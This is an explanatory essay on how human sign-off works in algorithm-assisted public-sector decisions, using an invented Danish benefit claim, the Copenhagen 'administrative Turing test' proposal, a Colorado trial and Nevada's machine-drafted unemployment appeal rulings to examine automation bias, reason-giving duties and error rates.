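# Human sign-off and accountability in algorithm-assisted public-sector decisions

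## What an official's sign-off is meant to secure

An administrative decision is a public body's binding ruling on one person's case. It might refuse a benefit, grant a visa or turn down a new garage. Traditionally an official, here called the caseworker, read the file, reached a view and wrote the decision letter. Software now does part of that work in many offices and all of it in some. Where it does only part, a caseworker often has to approve the result. That approval is the sign-off, by which the official adopts the decision and becomes answerable for it.

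People outside an agency can't easily tell what an official's approval achieves. The letter an applicant receives can look the same whether the caseworker studied the file and changed the outcome or clicked a button after ten seconds.

### One application, from filing to appeal

Karen Lund, an invented applicant, has halved her working hours to look after her nine-year-old son, who has a rare metabolic disease. She asks her municipality to make up the lost pay. Danish law compensates parents who care at home for a child with a "serious, chronic or long-term illness", provided that the condition makes home care necessary and a parent is the most suitable person to give it. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) uses the same provision in its own example.

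As soon as the form arrives, a program can check that nothing is missing and send the file either for fast-track processing or to someone for a closer look. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice, gives two British examples: the Home Office has used a tool that gave visa applications a risk rating, and the Department for Work and Pensions has used an algorithm to pick which benefit claims to investigate.

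A program then scores the case, for example by estimating how likely it is that the boy's illness counts as serious. In the rule-based version that Olsen and colleagues describe, experts write a table of serious illnesses, and if a disease is not in the table, a statement from the family doctor or the hospital determines whether it counts. A machine-learning system instead works out its rules from cases that officials have already decided. The crudest possible system would approve an application only if it exactly matched an earlier approved case, so it would wrongly reject almost anything new. Real systems handle new cases better because they generalise from a limited set of features, but some features, such as the applicant's gender or the punctuation in the case notes, can predict past outcomes without being lawful grounds for a decision.

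Lund's file also holds sixty pages of hospital letters, which a language model condenses to one page. Suppose the summary omits a specialist's letter explaining that the disease, though absent from the municipality's table, requires care day and night. Another program then drafts the decision and its reasons, refusing the claim because the disease is not in the table.

The caseworker now has a short summary, a low score and a fluent draft refusal. Signing takes a moment, while going back to the sixty pages would take an afternoon. Departing from what the model recommended or drafted is called an override, and here an override would be right. If the caseworker signs instead, Lund gets her letter and appeals to a higher administrative body. If that fails, she can go to court. Appeal officers may also use software, and one who works from the same one-page summary won't see the specialist's letter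 either.

### Human-only, hybrid and fully automated decisions

Olsen and colleagues sort decisions into three models. In a human-only decision, people do the reading, judging and writing. In a hybrid decision, software contributes to the substance and a person decides. In a fully automated decision, the system issues the result and nobody looks at the individual case. The initial decision and the appeal can follow different models, so a human officer may hear the appeal against an automated refusal.

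The term "hybrid" covers several arrangements. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, describe a range from software that only displays data, to software that suggests procedural steps, to software that suggests decisions, to full automation. One office can use several of these at once. The Danish illness-benefit system they describe automatically decides straightforward claims, which account for 70 to 80 per cent of decisions. Caseworkers in such an office therefore mainly see cases that call for discretion or lack essential data. In these cases the system proposes a step, a caseworker carries it out, and the case goes back into the system.

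The category matters in law. Data protection rules attach special limits and rights to a solely automated decision, one that an authority makes without real human involvement. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, sets out the British version. Since 5 February 2026, people facing a significant decision of this kind have had a right to information about it, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the outcome. Those particular safeguards stop once there is meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result. (European Union law draws a similar line, which Austria's scores for job-seekers put to the test.)

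Meaningful human involvement means review by someone with the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome. If Lund's caseworker reviewed her case this way, she loses the special rights but gets a person's judgement, which may be a fair exchange. The rights should still apply if the caseworker approved the decision without properly reviewing it, but Lund would first have to find that out.

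### Four purposes, and how they come apart

The most obvious purpose of a sign-off is to correct errors. The caseworker should notice if the summary leaves out a letter or the score is based on a wrong diagnosis code, and fix the error before the decision goes out.

Judging unusual facts is a different task, because a system can work exactly as designed and still give the wrong result in a case its designers did not foresee. The boy's disease is missing from the table because it is rare, which has no bearing on how ill he is. Deciding whether a parent is the most suitable carer also requires an evaluation that no table contains. Sales argues that humans should remain in the process as "safety-valves" in areas such as welfare and social housing, where a generally sound rule can be unfair to one family. He also points to the value of being heard by a fellow human being, which has little to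 do with accuracy. An official who signs a draft provides this only if they also listen to the person affected.

A sign-off should also give the applicant reasons she can challenge. If Lund knows that the refusal was based on the table, she can send in the specialist's letter, but if she is told only that she "does not meet the criteria", she won't know what to challenge.

And it should provide someone who answers for the result, to her, to a superior, to an ombudsman or to a court.

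A signature can provide this answerability without correcting any errors. The ten-second click puts a name on the letter, so the municipality knows whom to blame if the case goes wrong, but it does not supply the missing letter. Olsen and colleagues describe the fear of the "rubber stamp" as a fear that deference to the machine leaves nobody accountable. Formally, the signature makes a named official accountable where there might have been none, but this official had little to do with the decision and may be unable to explain it. That is hard on the applicant, and arguably on the official too, who is blamed for an error they had no time to find.

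### Reasons, delegation and discretion

The duty to give reasons is the legal duty to tell a person the facts and law behind a decision about them. According to Olsen and colleagues, an explanation generally gives the legal basis, the salient facts and the connection between the two, including any point on which the authority used its discretion. Danish law also requires the explanation to be truthful and to cite the specific provision rather than the statute as a whole. In one case, a municipality stopped a sick man's compensation and cited a new declaration from his doctor, without saying which part of it had changed the outcome. The parliamentary ombudsman criticised the explanation as insufficient.

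Countries differ on when officials must give reasons for a decision. Germany generally requires reasons for written decisions, except for some mass-produced ones, and German lawyers widely hold that the more discretion an authority has, the more it must explain. France generally requires reasons only for unfavourable decisions. The United Kingdom has no general duty to give them, though statutes impose one in many fields and courts infer one where fairness requires it. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, notes that British benefit claimants have a right to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal.

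Having to give reasons helps the official who writes them, as well as the applicant and the reviewing court. An English court, quoted in the New Law Journal, said that it "concentrates the mind" and makes a well-founded decision more likely. The court was speaking of judges, but the point readily applies to caseworkers. It assumes that whoever writes the reasons is also doing the reasoning. When a model supplies them, the caseworker sees a finished argument before forming a view, and this benefit may be lost even though the letter reads better than before. If a score decided the case and a language model then composed a plausible justification, the text may also misdescribe how the decision was made. Sales notes that courts already resist new reasons that human decision-makers produce after the event, and sees no cause to relax that concern for machines.

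Two further rules protect discretion, the freedom a law gives an official to choose between outcomes. One forbids improper delegation, which means handing the choice to somebody who has no authority to make it. When a statute gives a decision to a named person or body, that person or body must take it. British ministers may act through their officials, but Sales warns against assuming that this permission covers an automated system.

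The other rule forbids fettering a discretion, which means committing in advance to how it will be used. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's lay guide for British civil servants, gives the example of an authority that rigidly follows its own policy and ignores the circumstances of the case. An authority can have a policy as long as it remains willing to hear why a particular case is different. Lund's municipality may therefore keep its table of illnesses, but it may not rely on the table alone when the law requires it to decide whether a child is seriously ill.

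In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) link each of the two rules to who built the software. Officials who blindly follow an in-house algorithm risk fettering their discretion, while those who blindly follow an outside company's algorithm risk delegating their discretion to the developer. Zerilli et al. conclude that uncritical reliance "probably" breaches these principles. That caution seems right, because taking advice is lawful so long as the adviser does not dictate the result, and most hybrid systems are formally advisers. Sales suggests that an authority would need to show more than token oversight, by someone who had the authority and competence to change the decision and who considered all the relevant data. He also grants that consistency is valuable in administration, so a machine's output is not unlawful merely because it is uniform.

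### Appeal and judicial review

On appeal, a higher body reconsiders whether the decision was right and can usually replace it. In judicial review, a court decides whether the authority acted lawfully and typically leaves the merits alone. It checks whether the authority had the power to make the decision, followed a fair procedure, weighed the relevant matters and stayed within the range of reasonable outcomes. If the authority failed on any of these, the court usually quashes the decision, treating it as though it had never been made, and sends the case back. Lund could therefore win in court and then be refused again, with better reasons.

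Courts dealt with unthinking decisions well before AI. The Government Legal Department describes a 2016 case in which a man's first application for a business visa had failed because it contained a false document. He applied again with considerable new evidence. The Home Office relied on the first refusal to reject him again and did not mention the new evidence, which the court held was irrational. Lund would have much the same complaint if her caseworker signed without reading the specialist's letter.

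Proving it would be harder, because judicial review relies mostly on written evidence and courts do not ordinarily order the authority to disclose its documents, although the authority must explain the relevant facts candidly. Sales expects challenges to opaque systems to require disclosure of code, expert witnesses and sometimes cross-examination, which a benefit claimant can rarely afford. An English court must also normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been substantially the same without the error, so a careless sign-off on a correct draft may have no legal consequence. In September 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, the official law reform body, opened a project on automated public decisions and called judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising them, as Legal Futures reported in *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission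 projects*.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in cockpit crews. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) describe two kinds of mistake it causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it, as when Lund's caseworker never thinks to look for a specialist's letter that the summary left out. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice, as when the caseworker has the letter on the desk and signs the refusal anyway. Kazim and Tomlinson link over-reliance to the rule against fettering and to the duty of inquiry, which requires officials to learn the relevant facts before they decide. When they wrote, courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

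The opposite failing is unwarranted distrust, which researchers call "disuse". A caseworker who has seen the software make a few mistakes may start to ignore it altogether, even when it correctly warns that a draft contradicts the hospital's statement.

Neither failing shows up in a simple count of overrides. A caseworker who approves 98 drafts out of 100 may be asleep at the desk or may have received 98 good drafts, and frequent overrides can mean vigilance or prejudice. To tell them apart one has to know which drafts were wrong and what the caseworker could have seen at the time. (Dutch experiments on officials and algorithmic advice get at part of this by controlling the advice.)

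Zerilli and colleagues argue that where a machine clearly outperforms humans at a subtask, officials should be unable to interfere with its output, because doing so can make the results worse. This is sensible for adding up Lund's lost wages, but it fits badly with deciding who should care for her son, where the law calls for an official who is free to disagree with the draft.

### Four questions for every case

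In Lund's case, a model wrote the refusal, but the sorting, the score and the summary had already shaped it.

The person who corrects a mistake has to be someone who could have found the missing letter and had the time and authority to act on it, and a job title does not establish that.

In this case, the caseworker whose name is on the refusal is accountable for it, and ultimately so is the municipality, whether or not either can reconstruct how the decision was reached.

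A public body can use overrides to retrain a model if somebody records them along with the reason. Uncorrected mistakes can also enter the training data. Retraining a model on decisions that its own earlier output shaped creates a feedback loop. Lund's refusal would then enter the training data as a correct decision, and the next child with the same disease could start with a lower score.

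## A Copenhagen proposal to compare human and machine drafts blind

One proposal for addressing the feedback loop came from the University of Copenhagen in 2019. Three legal scholars and a computer scientist (Olsen and colleagues) suggested that a public body let a model draft some of its decisions, have people continue to draft others, and require an official to sign every one. In part of the plan, the official reads a human draft and a machine draft of the same case without knowing which is which. They called this the "administrative Turing test", after Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a judge who exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine can tell them apart.

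Their example is "Parent A", who claims lost earnings under the same provision as Karen Lund. The municipality considers the child's illness not serious enough. In a revised version, published as a book chapter in 2021, Olsen and colleagues limit the idea to offices that decide many similar cases on paper and rely on their own earlier decisions. They mention land use, consumer complaints, procurement complaints and certain benefits. Lund's claim only partly fits, because a model can compare a diagnosis with past cases, but other families' files are a poor guide to who should care for her son.

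### The same reasons from a person and a machine

The proposal rests on the legal claim that a decision drafted with a model's help needs the same reasons as one a person wrote alone, and no more. Olsen and colleagues reach this claim by distinguishing causal from legal explanation. A causal explanation describes what happened inside the person or system that produced the decision, while a legal explanation is what the existing duty to give reasons requires.

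When a caseworker refuses Parent A, nobody expects the letter to describe the caseworker's neurons, training or upbringing, although all of these shaped the outcome. Such a letter could be accurate and still not tell Parent A why the illness did not qualify. The same is true, they argue, of a description of the calculations inside a model. They compare the official to a professional translator who starts from Google Translate. The program's algorithm is secret, but the quality of the finished translation is what matters.

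A municipality could therefore use a model that nobody fully understands, as long as the letter meets the ordinary standard. The four favour more transparent algorithms in general and object only to making transparency a condition of use. They also see an advantage in a single standard, because the authority remains fully responsible and anyone can question it in ordinary language.

The ordinary standard for explaining a decision is modest. A Danish authority may use stock phrases, or just state that a doctor's certificate is missing if that decided the case. Three of the four authors conceded in *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that holding machines to the present standard could entrench institutions' reluctance to go into detail.

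A harder problem is truthfulness. The 2019 paper describes Danish law as requiring an explanation to "correctly set forth the grounds that led to the decision", but in the 2021 chapter Olsen and colleagues write of "the grounds that support the decision". These grounds can differ when a score decides the case and a language model justifies it afterwards. A paragraph about the table of illnesses may support Lund's refusal without having led to it. The argument for treating machine drafts like any others therefore holds only if the caseworker reads the file, agrees with the paragraph and refuses for that reason, because the grounds in the letter are then the caseworker's own. If the caseworker merely signs, nobody refused the claim on those grounds.

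Olsen and colleagues respond to the worry about rubber-stamping by arguing that uncritical approval does harm only if the drafts are legally worse than what people would have written unaided. This has some merit, since a careless signature on a sound draft hurts no one. But a model can match people on average and still do worse on rare diseases, such as the one Lund's son has. The argument also requires someone to know how good the drafts are, and an office that signs everything will not find that out.

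Other lawyers think applicants are owed more. In *Citizens' Right to Information and the Principle of Good Administration*, Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt start from the right to good administration in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They expect that the EU Court of Justice may require an explanation to cover the types of personal data that went into the system, its output, how it works and which criteria it applied, as well as the usual legal considerations. They rely mainly on a ruling about the automated screening of airline passengers, in which the Court held that people must be able to understand how the criteria and the system work before they decide whether to sue. The Charter right binds national authorities only when they apply EU law, so it might not help Lund with a claim under a Danish statute.

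Data protection law requires more. In a case about a private credit-scoring company, the Court held that people subject to automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Küçüksu and Olsen, in *AI i den offentlige sektor* ("AI in the public sector"), consider this requirement largely covered by the Danish duty to give reasons. That seems to overstate the overlap, because a letter that cites the table of illnesses satisfies the duty as Olsen reads it, and Lund could read such a letter without learning that a model had scored her or what information it had used.

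Like the other camp, Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt do not ask for the model's mathematics. The two camps disagree about whether to ask for the data, the score and the criteria. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, a study of the duty to give reasons in EU law, takes a middle position, concluding that the duty is a useful starting point for decisions informed by AI but leaves several matters unclear.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi object on moral grounds in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*. They argue that giving someone adequate reasons is part of respecting them as an agent, and that a prediction no human can understand compromises this. The Copenhagen reply would be that brains are inscrutable too. That is true, but an applicant can ask an official what they meant, and officials have different quirks, whereas one model applies the same hidden quirk to every file. A model is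 also easier to test, because a municipality can change the applicant's gender, run the case again and see whether the score changes, which it can't do with a caseworker. That seems a good reason to want some access to the system, even if the letter to Lund never mentions it.

### Why the model needs fresh human decisions

A model that learns from past decisions does roughly what caseworkers do when they look up similar cases, but Olsen and colleagues think the two respond differently to change. People read old cases in a wider context, so practice can shift while the wording of the law stays the same. Their model has only its texts to draw on. Once it starts drafting decisions, the authority has to choose what to do with the new ones, and Olsen and colleagues reject both obvious options.

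If the authority stops training the model after the first round, the model will continue to rely on an increasingly outdated set of cases. The 2021 chapter calls this a "freezing of time" and gives an example that fits Lund closely, in which doctors identify a new disease or change how they diagnose an old one, but the model's drafts don't reflect the change.

If the authority retrains the model on the new decisions, it creates the feedback loop, because the model largely wrote them. The data don't show which mistaken refusals came from the model, and such refusals become more numerous with each round of training.

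Current language models make the dilemma less severe, because a municipality can give a model a new medical guideline along with the case file, and the model can apply it without retraining. But someone still has to notice that practice should change and write the guideline, and staff who never work a case from scratch may be slow to notice.

As an example of human flexibility, the four say that caseworkers respond to the allocation of resources, which they describe as hidden from the explicit law. This example is awkward. If caseworkers refuse more parents when the budget is tight and write "not serious enough" in the letters, the reasons are untruthful, and a model retrained on those letters will keep producing the extra refusals after the budget recovers.

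### Splitting the caseload

The first design keeps a supply of human drafting by dividing the work at random:

1. The authority sends a share of its cases, for example 80 per cent, to the model for drafting and the other 20 per cent to people.
2. All the drafts go to a caseworker, who finalises and signs each decision. The 2021 version gives this job to a senior civil servant, such as a head of office.
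3. The authority pools all the final decisions and regularly retrains the model on them.

Olsen and colleagues also hope that, as a side effect, caseworkers who know how the system works may take more care to keep decisions up to date.

Take an office with 10,000 cases a year. The model drafts 8,000 and people draft 2,000. If the signing officials edit 10 per cent of the machine drafts, that makes 800 edited texts. Together with the 2,000 human drafts, 2,800 final decisions carry new human input, and the other 7,200 are the model's own words. The result depends heavily on how much the officials edit:

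| Machine drafts edited | Final texts with new human input | Final texts wholly the model's |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,160 | 7,840 |
| 10% | 2,800 | 7,200 |
| 30% | 4,400 | 5,600 |

These figures, like a count of overrides, are weak evidence of quality, and an "edit" may be only a changed comma. Retraining can also reinforce the model's mistakes if officials correct too few of them. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 applications concern a newly recognised disease and that all 50 should be granted. The random split sends about 40 to the model, which refuses them all, and 10 to people, who grant them all. If officials correct 10 per cent of the 40 refusals, the pool contains 14 grants and 36 refusals, so retraining on it would favour refusal. Officials would have to correct at least 16 of the 40 refusals for grants to outnumber refusals.

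So a 20 per cent human share slows the loop without necessarily breaking it. The authority could give human-drafted cases more weight in training. Counting each of the 10 four times would turn 14 grants into 44, against the same 36 refusals. The proposal says only that all final decisions go into the pool. (An edit is also worth more to developers if the office records what changed and why.)

The random split could also show how much the draft affects the final decision, though the proposal does not develop this use. Because chance alone determines whether a person or a machine writes the draft, the two groups of applicants should be alike, and any large difference in their outcomes comes from the drafting. With 8,000 cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, a gap in refusal rates of more than about 2.5 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. If officials reviewed every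 draft thoroughly, the gap would be close to zero. A wide gap would mean that the draft often determines the outcome, but it would not show which group's decisions were right.

### Two drafts of the same case

The second design, the administrative Turing test, puts the two kinds of drafter side by side:

1. The authority picks a share of its cases, for example 10 per cent, and gives each one both to a caseworker and to the model.
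2. Each writes a draft decision with reasons.
3. Both drafts go to the signing official without their authors' names, in a standard format that makes the style harder to recognise.
4. The official chooses the draft that is more convincing on the case and explains it better to the citizen, then finalises and signs it.
5. The final decision goes into the data from which the model learns.

The authority can use this test alone or together with the split caseload. In the office with 10,000 cases, the test covers 1,000. If the model drafts everything else, the test requires 1,000 extra human drafts. At two hours a draft, an invented but plausible figure, these take 2,000 hours, or somewhat more than one full-time post. The official also has to read 1,000 extra drafts, which adds 250 hours at fifteen minutes each.

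Combining the designs removes most of the extra work. People already draft 2,000 randomly chosen cases under the split, so the office can pick 1,000 of those and have the model draft them as well. The model's drafts add almost no work, so only the official's 250 hours remain. The split itself still commits the office to 4,000 hours of human drafting a year.

The test tells the office how often its officials prefer the model's draft. For a preference rate near one half, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. If officials choose the model's draft 520 times out of 1,000, the true rate could plausibly lie between 49 and 55 per cent, so the office can't say that they favour either drafter. If they choose it 550 times, the range is 52 to 58 per cent, and the office can say that they favour the model. For a subgroup of 50 cases the margin grows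 to about 14 points, so the test is least precise for unusual applications like Lund's. The formula also assumes that the 1,000 choices are independent. If a single head of office makes them all, the result may mostly reflect one person's taste.

The proposal is less clear about what would count as passing. In their introduction, Olsen and colleagues would allow machine decisions only when a caseworker "cannot immediately tell the difference" between them and human ones. In the design itself, however, the official picks the better draft without guessing whether a person or the model wrote it. A model that wrote far clearer letters than the staff would fail the first test but easily pass the second. The four authors do not say what preference rate should lead an authority to extend or withdraw the model's use.

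### Convincing and correct

An official who picks the more convincing draft may pick the wrong one. Suppose the human drafter in Lund's case reads the specialist's letter and writes a clumsy draft in Lund's favour, while the model works from the one-page summary and produces a clear refusal. An official who compares only the two texts could well prefer the refusal. If both drafters worked from the summary, both would refuse, and the official would have no correct draft to choose. The comparison protects Lund only if the human drafter and the official both have access to the full file and time to consult it.

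The overall preference rate also does not separate the quality of the writing from the quality of the decision. If the two drafts reached the same outcome in 900 of the 1,000 cases, reviewers could prefer the model's draft in 60 per cent of all comparisons mainly because its letters were better written in those 900. The other 100 cases, where the drafts reached opposite outcomes, matter more to applicants. An authority could send those to a second reviewer who works from the file and sees neither draft. The margin of error on 100 cases is about 10 percentage points, but the authority can also examine the specific disagreement in each case.

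Retraining adds to the difficulty because the model learns from the winning drafts. If officials prefer confident drafts, it will learn to sound confident. According to a Harvard article on 72,191 Turing-like tests of various AI models, such tests measure whether people can tell machine from human, and a system can be wrong and still pass.

Passing for human has in any case become easy. In 2019 it was unclear whether a machine could write a decision that a caseworker would take for a colleague's. In the experiment reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), people took GPT-4 for a human in 54 per cent of five-minute text conversations, against 22 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, according to a summary by the think tank AEI, *Did AI Just Pass the Turing Test?* (2024). The judges in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reached the verdict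 in its title by reading finished transcripts, without asking questions themselves, which is closer to the position of an official reading drafts. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so finding in 2026 that a model's drafts passed for human would tell an authority very little about whether they were right.

Blinding is still useful against automation bias. Olsen and colleagues cite research on this bias and present their designs as a way to reduce it. An official who doesn't know which draft the machine wrote can't defer to it or reject it for that reason. But this protects only the cases with two drafts. In the other 9,000, the official sees one draft, as Lund's caseworker did, and the temptation to sign it is just as strong.

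The blind comparison also works only while the official can't tell which draft is the machine's. A standard format hides the layout and the greeting, but a model may still stand out by never misspelling a word, or by citing three precedents where the staff cite one. Officials who read hundreds of pairs will probably pick up such habits. An authority could check by asking them to guess the author after each choice. If they guessed right about half the time, the blinding worked. Templates strict enough to hide these habits may leave little room for Lund's circumstances. Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt point to a case in which the EU Court found reasons chosen from a predetermined list too general.

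In the 2019 version, applicants also do not learn whether a human or a machine drafted their decision. They can challenge its legal justification, but they cannot demand insight into the "neurological or algorithmic computations" behind it. The 2021 version drops that restriction and leaves the matter open. By 2022, Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt saw a problem of trust, writing in Verfassungsblog that people may accept a boilerplate explanation from a human but reject the same words from a machine.

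The design does not need this secrecy. The official has to be blind until the choice is made, but the applicant doesn't, so the municipality could tell Lund in the letter. (Whether people have a right to know about the AI is unsettled in British asylum cases.) Openness could matter on appeal. If a caseworker had drafted a grant and the official chose the model's refusal, the rejected draft would be Lund's best evidence, although access to it would depend on the rules for internal documents.

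### Trials since 2019

No public body is known to have run the administrative Turing test on live decisions. Its authors described the 2021 version as an idea to develop into a proof of concept. Olsen and Hildebrandt have since continued with LEXplain, a project on AI casework and the duty to give reasons that involves the tax and social authorities of Denmark and Norway. The University of Bergen's *LEXplain* page states a stricter principle than the 2019 paper did, that authorities cannot use the technology in a way that satisfies the rule of law unless it supports the duty to give reasons.

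Danish law has been an obstacle to public-sector AI. Between 2020 and 2022 the government, municipalities and regions launched 40 AI pilot projects. Küçüksu and Olsen report that when the consultancy Deloitte evaluated the projects in 2024, 22 had finished and authorities had put only six of those into use. Legal uncertainty was the second most common difficulty, after problems with data. The Danish data protection authority regards AI as an especially intensive way of processing personal data and wants an explicit legal basis for it, which the older welfare statutes do not contain. The government circulated a draft law in February 2026 but had to abandon it when an election was called. Municipalities have still gone ahead with some tools. In August 2026 the parliamentary ombudsman began asking several municipalities, including Copenhagen, Aarhus and Odense, how they ensure that their AI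 tools comply with administrative law (Danish Ombudsman, *The Ombudsman inquires about municipalities' use of AI for case processing*, 2026).

The closest thing to a trial took place in Colorado, where Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool for the state's unemployment insurance office (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, a caseworker, called an adjudicator, sends them follow-up questions. The tool suggests topics and drafts the questions, and the caseworker edits them. Eight caseworkers produced 788 sets of questions for 200 old claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Six reviewers from the quality assurance team and senior management then compared sets in pairs, without knowing their origin, and judged which would be better to send to a real person. Some pairs included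 questions the model had written alone or questions the office had originally sent.

Reviewers preferred the questions written by the model alone to those actually sent in 54 per cent of 90 comparisons, preferred the originals in 31 per cent, and rated the rest equal. With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance. But reviewers also preferred the questions caseworkers wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals, by 56 per cent to 26. They found no clear difference in quality between the questions caseworkers wrote with the tool and those they wrote without it. The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could also be due to chance, although all eight caseworkers called it useful.

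The drafts in this trial were questions to claimants rather than decisions about them, so the trial doesn't show whether reviewers can spot a wrong outcome in a well-written draft. But it is relevant to how the human drafts for comparison are chosen. Magesh and colleagues offer several explanations for why unaided staff did well: the volunteers may have been better than average, they had no backlog, and people who know they are in a trial tend to take more care. The last would be a daily problem in a Copenhagen-style test, because caseworkers who knew that a rival draft existed would probably write better ones than usual. The authority would then underestimate how the model compared with its ordinary work. It could largely avoid this by drawing the double-drafted cases from those that caseworkers draft anyway, without telling them which ones.

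## Nevada's machine-drafted rulings on unemployment appeals

Nevada's employment agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), has paid for a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, whereas Colorado's tool drafted questions for claimants. A language model run by Google writes the ruling and a state official signs it. No other American state had a similar system when Nevada announced the plan in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

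The agency sought help after the pandemic overwhelmed it. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, Carl Stanfield, who runs DETR's information technology, recalled that weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000. By 2023, more than 40,000 appeals were waiting.

### From the hearing to the signature

In an ordinary appeal, a caseworker, called an appeals referee, holds a hearing where all sides give evidence. The caseworker then goes back through the record, looks up the law and writes a ruling within 30 days. The new process leaves the hearing alone and changes what follows:

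1. The caseworker holds the hearing by video call, and the agency has it transcribed.
2. The model receives the transcript and the documents in the case. It also searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals for relevant passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, because the model writes with the retrieved texts to hand and doesn't rely on its training alone.
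3. The model drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim.
4. The caseworker checks the draft and the law it cites. A caseworker who agrees signs and issues the ruling. One who disagrees revises it, and the agency looks into the discrepancy.

DETR also plans to refine the model from caseworkers' feedback.

Unlike Karen Lund's caseworker, who worked from a one-page summary, the person who signs a ruling in Nevada has heard the witnesses. "They were there," Stanfield told Route Fifty. A caseworker who spent an hour discussing a doctor's note has a fair chance of noticing that the draft ignores it.

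Two state workers will take part in the process, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (March 2026). One is the caseworker who signs, but neither the article nor the agency's own description of the tool explains what the other does. In 2024 DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, promised only that at least one caseworker would review each recommendation. The other worker would provide a real second check by reading the record and judging the draft independently, but not by merely uploading the transcript.

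### The contract and the tests

Nevada's Board of Examiners, made up of the governor, attorney general and secretary of state, approved the contract in August 2024. The board's *Public Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2024) lists a maximum of $1,025,750, all federal money, payable to a reseller called Carahsoft. At the quarterly rates listed there, this covers one year of development and support. The $2.6 million in later press reports is the price of the whole project, of which DETR had spent about $1.1 million by March 2026. DETR justified the purchase by citing its backlog and a shortage of appeals staff.

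The contract requires the model to reach the correct decision in 90 per cent of cases, as judged by state workers. Sewell wants the actual rate to be somewhat higher, but the agency has not reported it. If the workers tend to defer to a fluent draft, the measured rate will be too high.

DETR tested the tool on old appeals. It sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, and it did not gather information from all the documents. Sewell told The Nevada Independent that both problems had been fixed, but that teaching the model to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought."

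A caseworker can catch a wrong citation by looking it up, but a document missing from the draft is harder to catch because nothing in the text points to it. Noticing the omission depends on what the caseworker remembers from the hearing.

The agency had run dozens of tests by the time it signed the contract, too few to confirm a 90 per cent success rate. If 45 drafts out of 50 were correct, the true rate could plausibly be between 79 and 96 per cent. With 450 correct out of 500, the range would narrow to between 87 and 92 per cent. DETR's public accounts give no count for the later tests.

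To fill the gap, critics most often cite an outside study by researchers at Yale and Stanford, which found that commercial legal research tools built on the same technique gave wrong or misleading answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Those tools used 2024 models, which were far weaker than today's, and answered general legal questions, whereas Nevada's tool drafts rulings from the record of one hearing. The study was a good reason to test Nevada's tool carefully, but it is weak evidence of how often the tool is wrong now.

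### How much time the tool saves

Officials have often said that the tool takes five minutes, a figure that covers only the draft. In June 2024 Stanfield compared this with an average of three hours for a caseworker, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. In 2026 an agency spokesperson said that human review can add 10 to 30 minutes, so a ruling can take 15 to 35 minutes. The agency now says that a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours without the tool.

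| Time to write the ruling without the tool | Draft plus 10-minute review | Draft plus 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes longer | 25 minutes longer |
| 1 hour | 45 minutes saved | 25 minutes saved |
| 3 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes saved | 2 hours 25 minutes saved |

The caseworker doesn't have to watch the model work, so only the review takes staff time. Even a quick review of a simple ruling takes as long as writing the ruling unaided. If three hours is the average writing time, the overall saving is still large, because a thousand rulings would take 3,000 hours to write unaided and at most 500 hours to review.

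Thirty minutes may not be enough to review a draft. Stanfield has said that a hearing can last five hours. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the transcript would run to 45,000 words and take about three hours to read. Even a one-hour hearing produces about 9,000 words, or 36 minutes of reading. A caseworker who finishes in half an hour is therefore mostly checking the draft against memory and notes. This favours a fast model, because a caseworker who receives the draft on the day of the hearing still remembers what was said.

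The agency's estimate of how long the review takes has increased. In May 2025, Stanfield told Route Fifty that the model took two minutes and the caseworker three to five. The later estimate of 10 to 30 minutes seems more consistent with an actual check, but a review that long removes much of the time saved in short cases.

### How many wrong rulings get through

If the model only just meets its contract, 100 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the number of wrong rulings that reach claimants is 100 multiplied by the share of wrong drafts that caseworkers miss. The table also shows the results for a model that is right 95 per cent of the time.

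| Share of wrong drafts that caseworkers catch | Wrong rulings per 1,000 if 10% of drafts are wrong | Wrong rulings per 1,000 if 5% of drafts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 20% | 80 | 40 |

The catch rates are illustrative, because DETR has given a target for the model but none for the people who check it. The number of wrong rulings depends heavily on these rates. Going from careful to careless review multiplies it by eight, while halving the model's errors only halves it.

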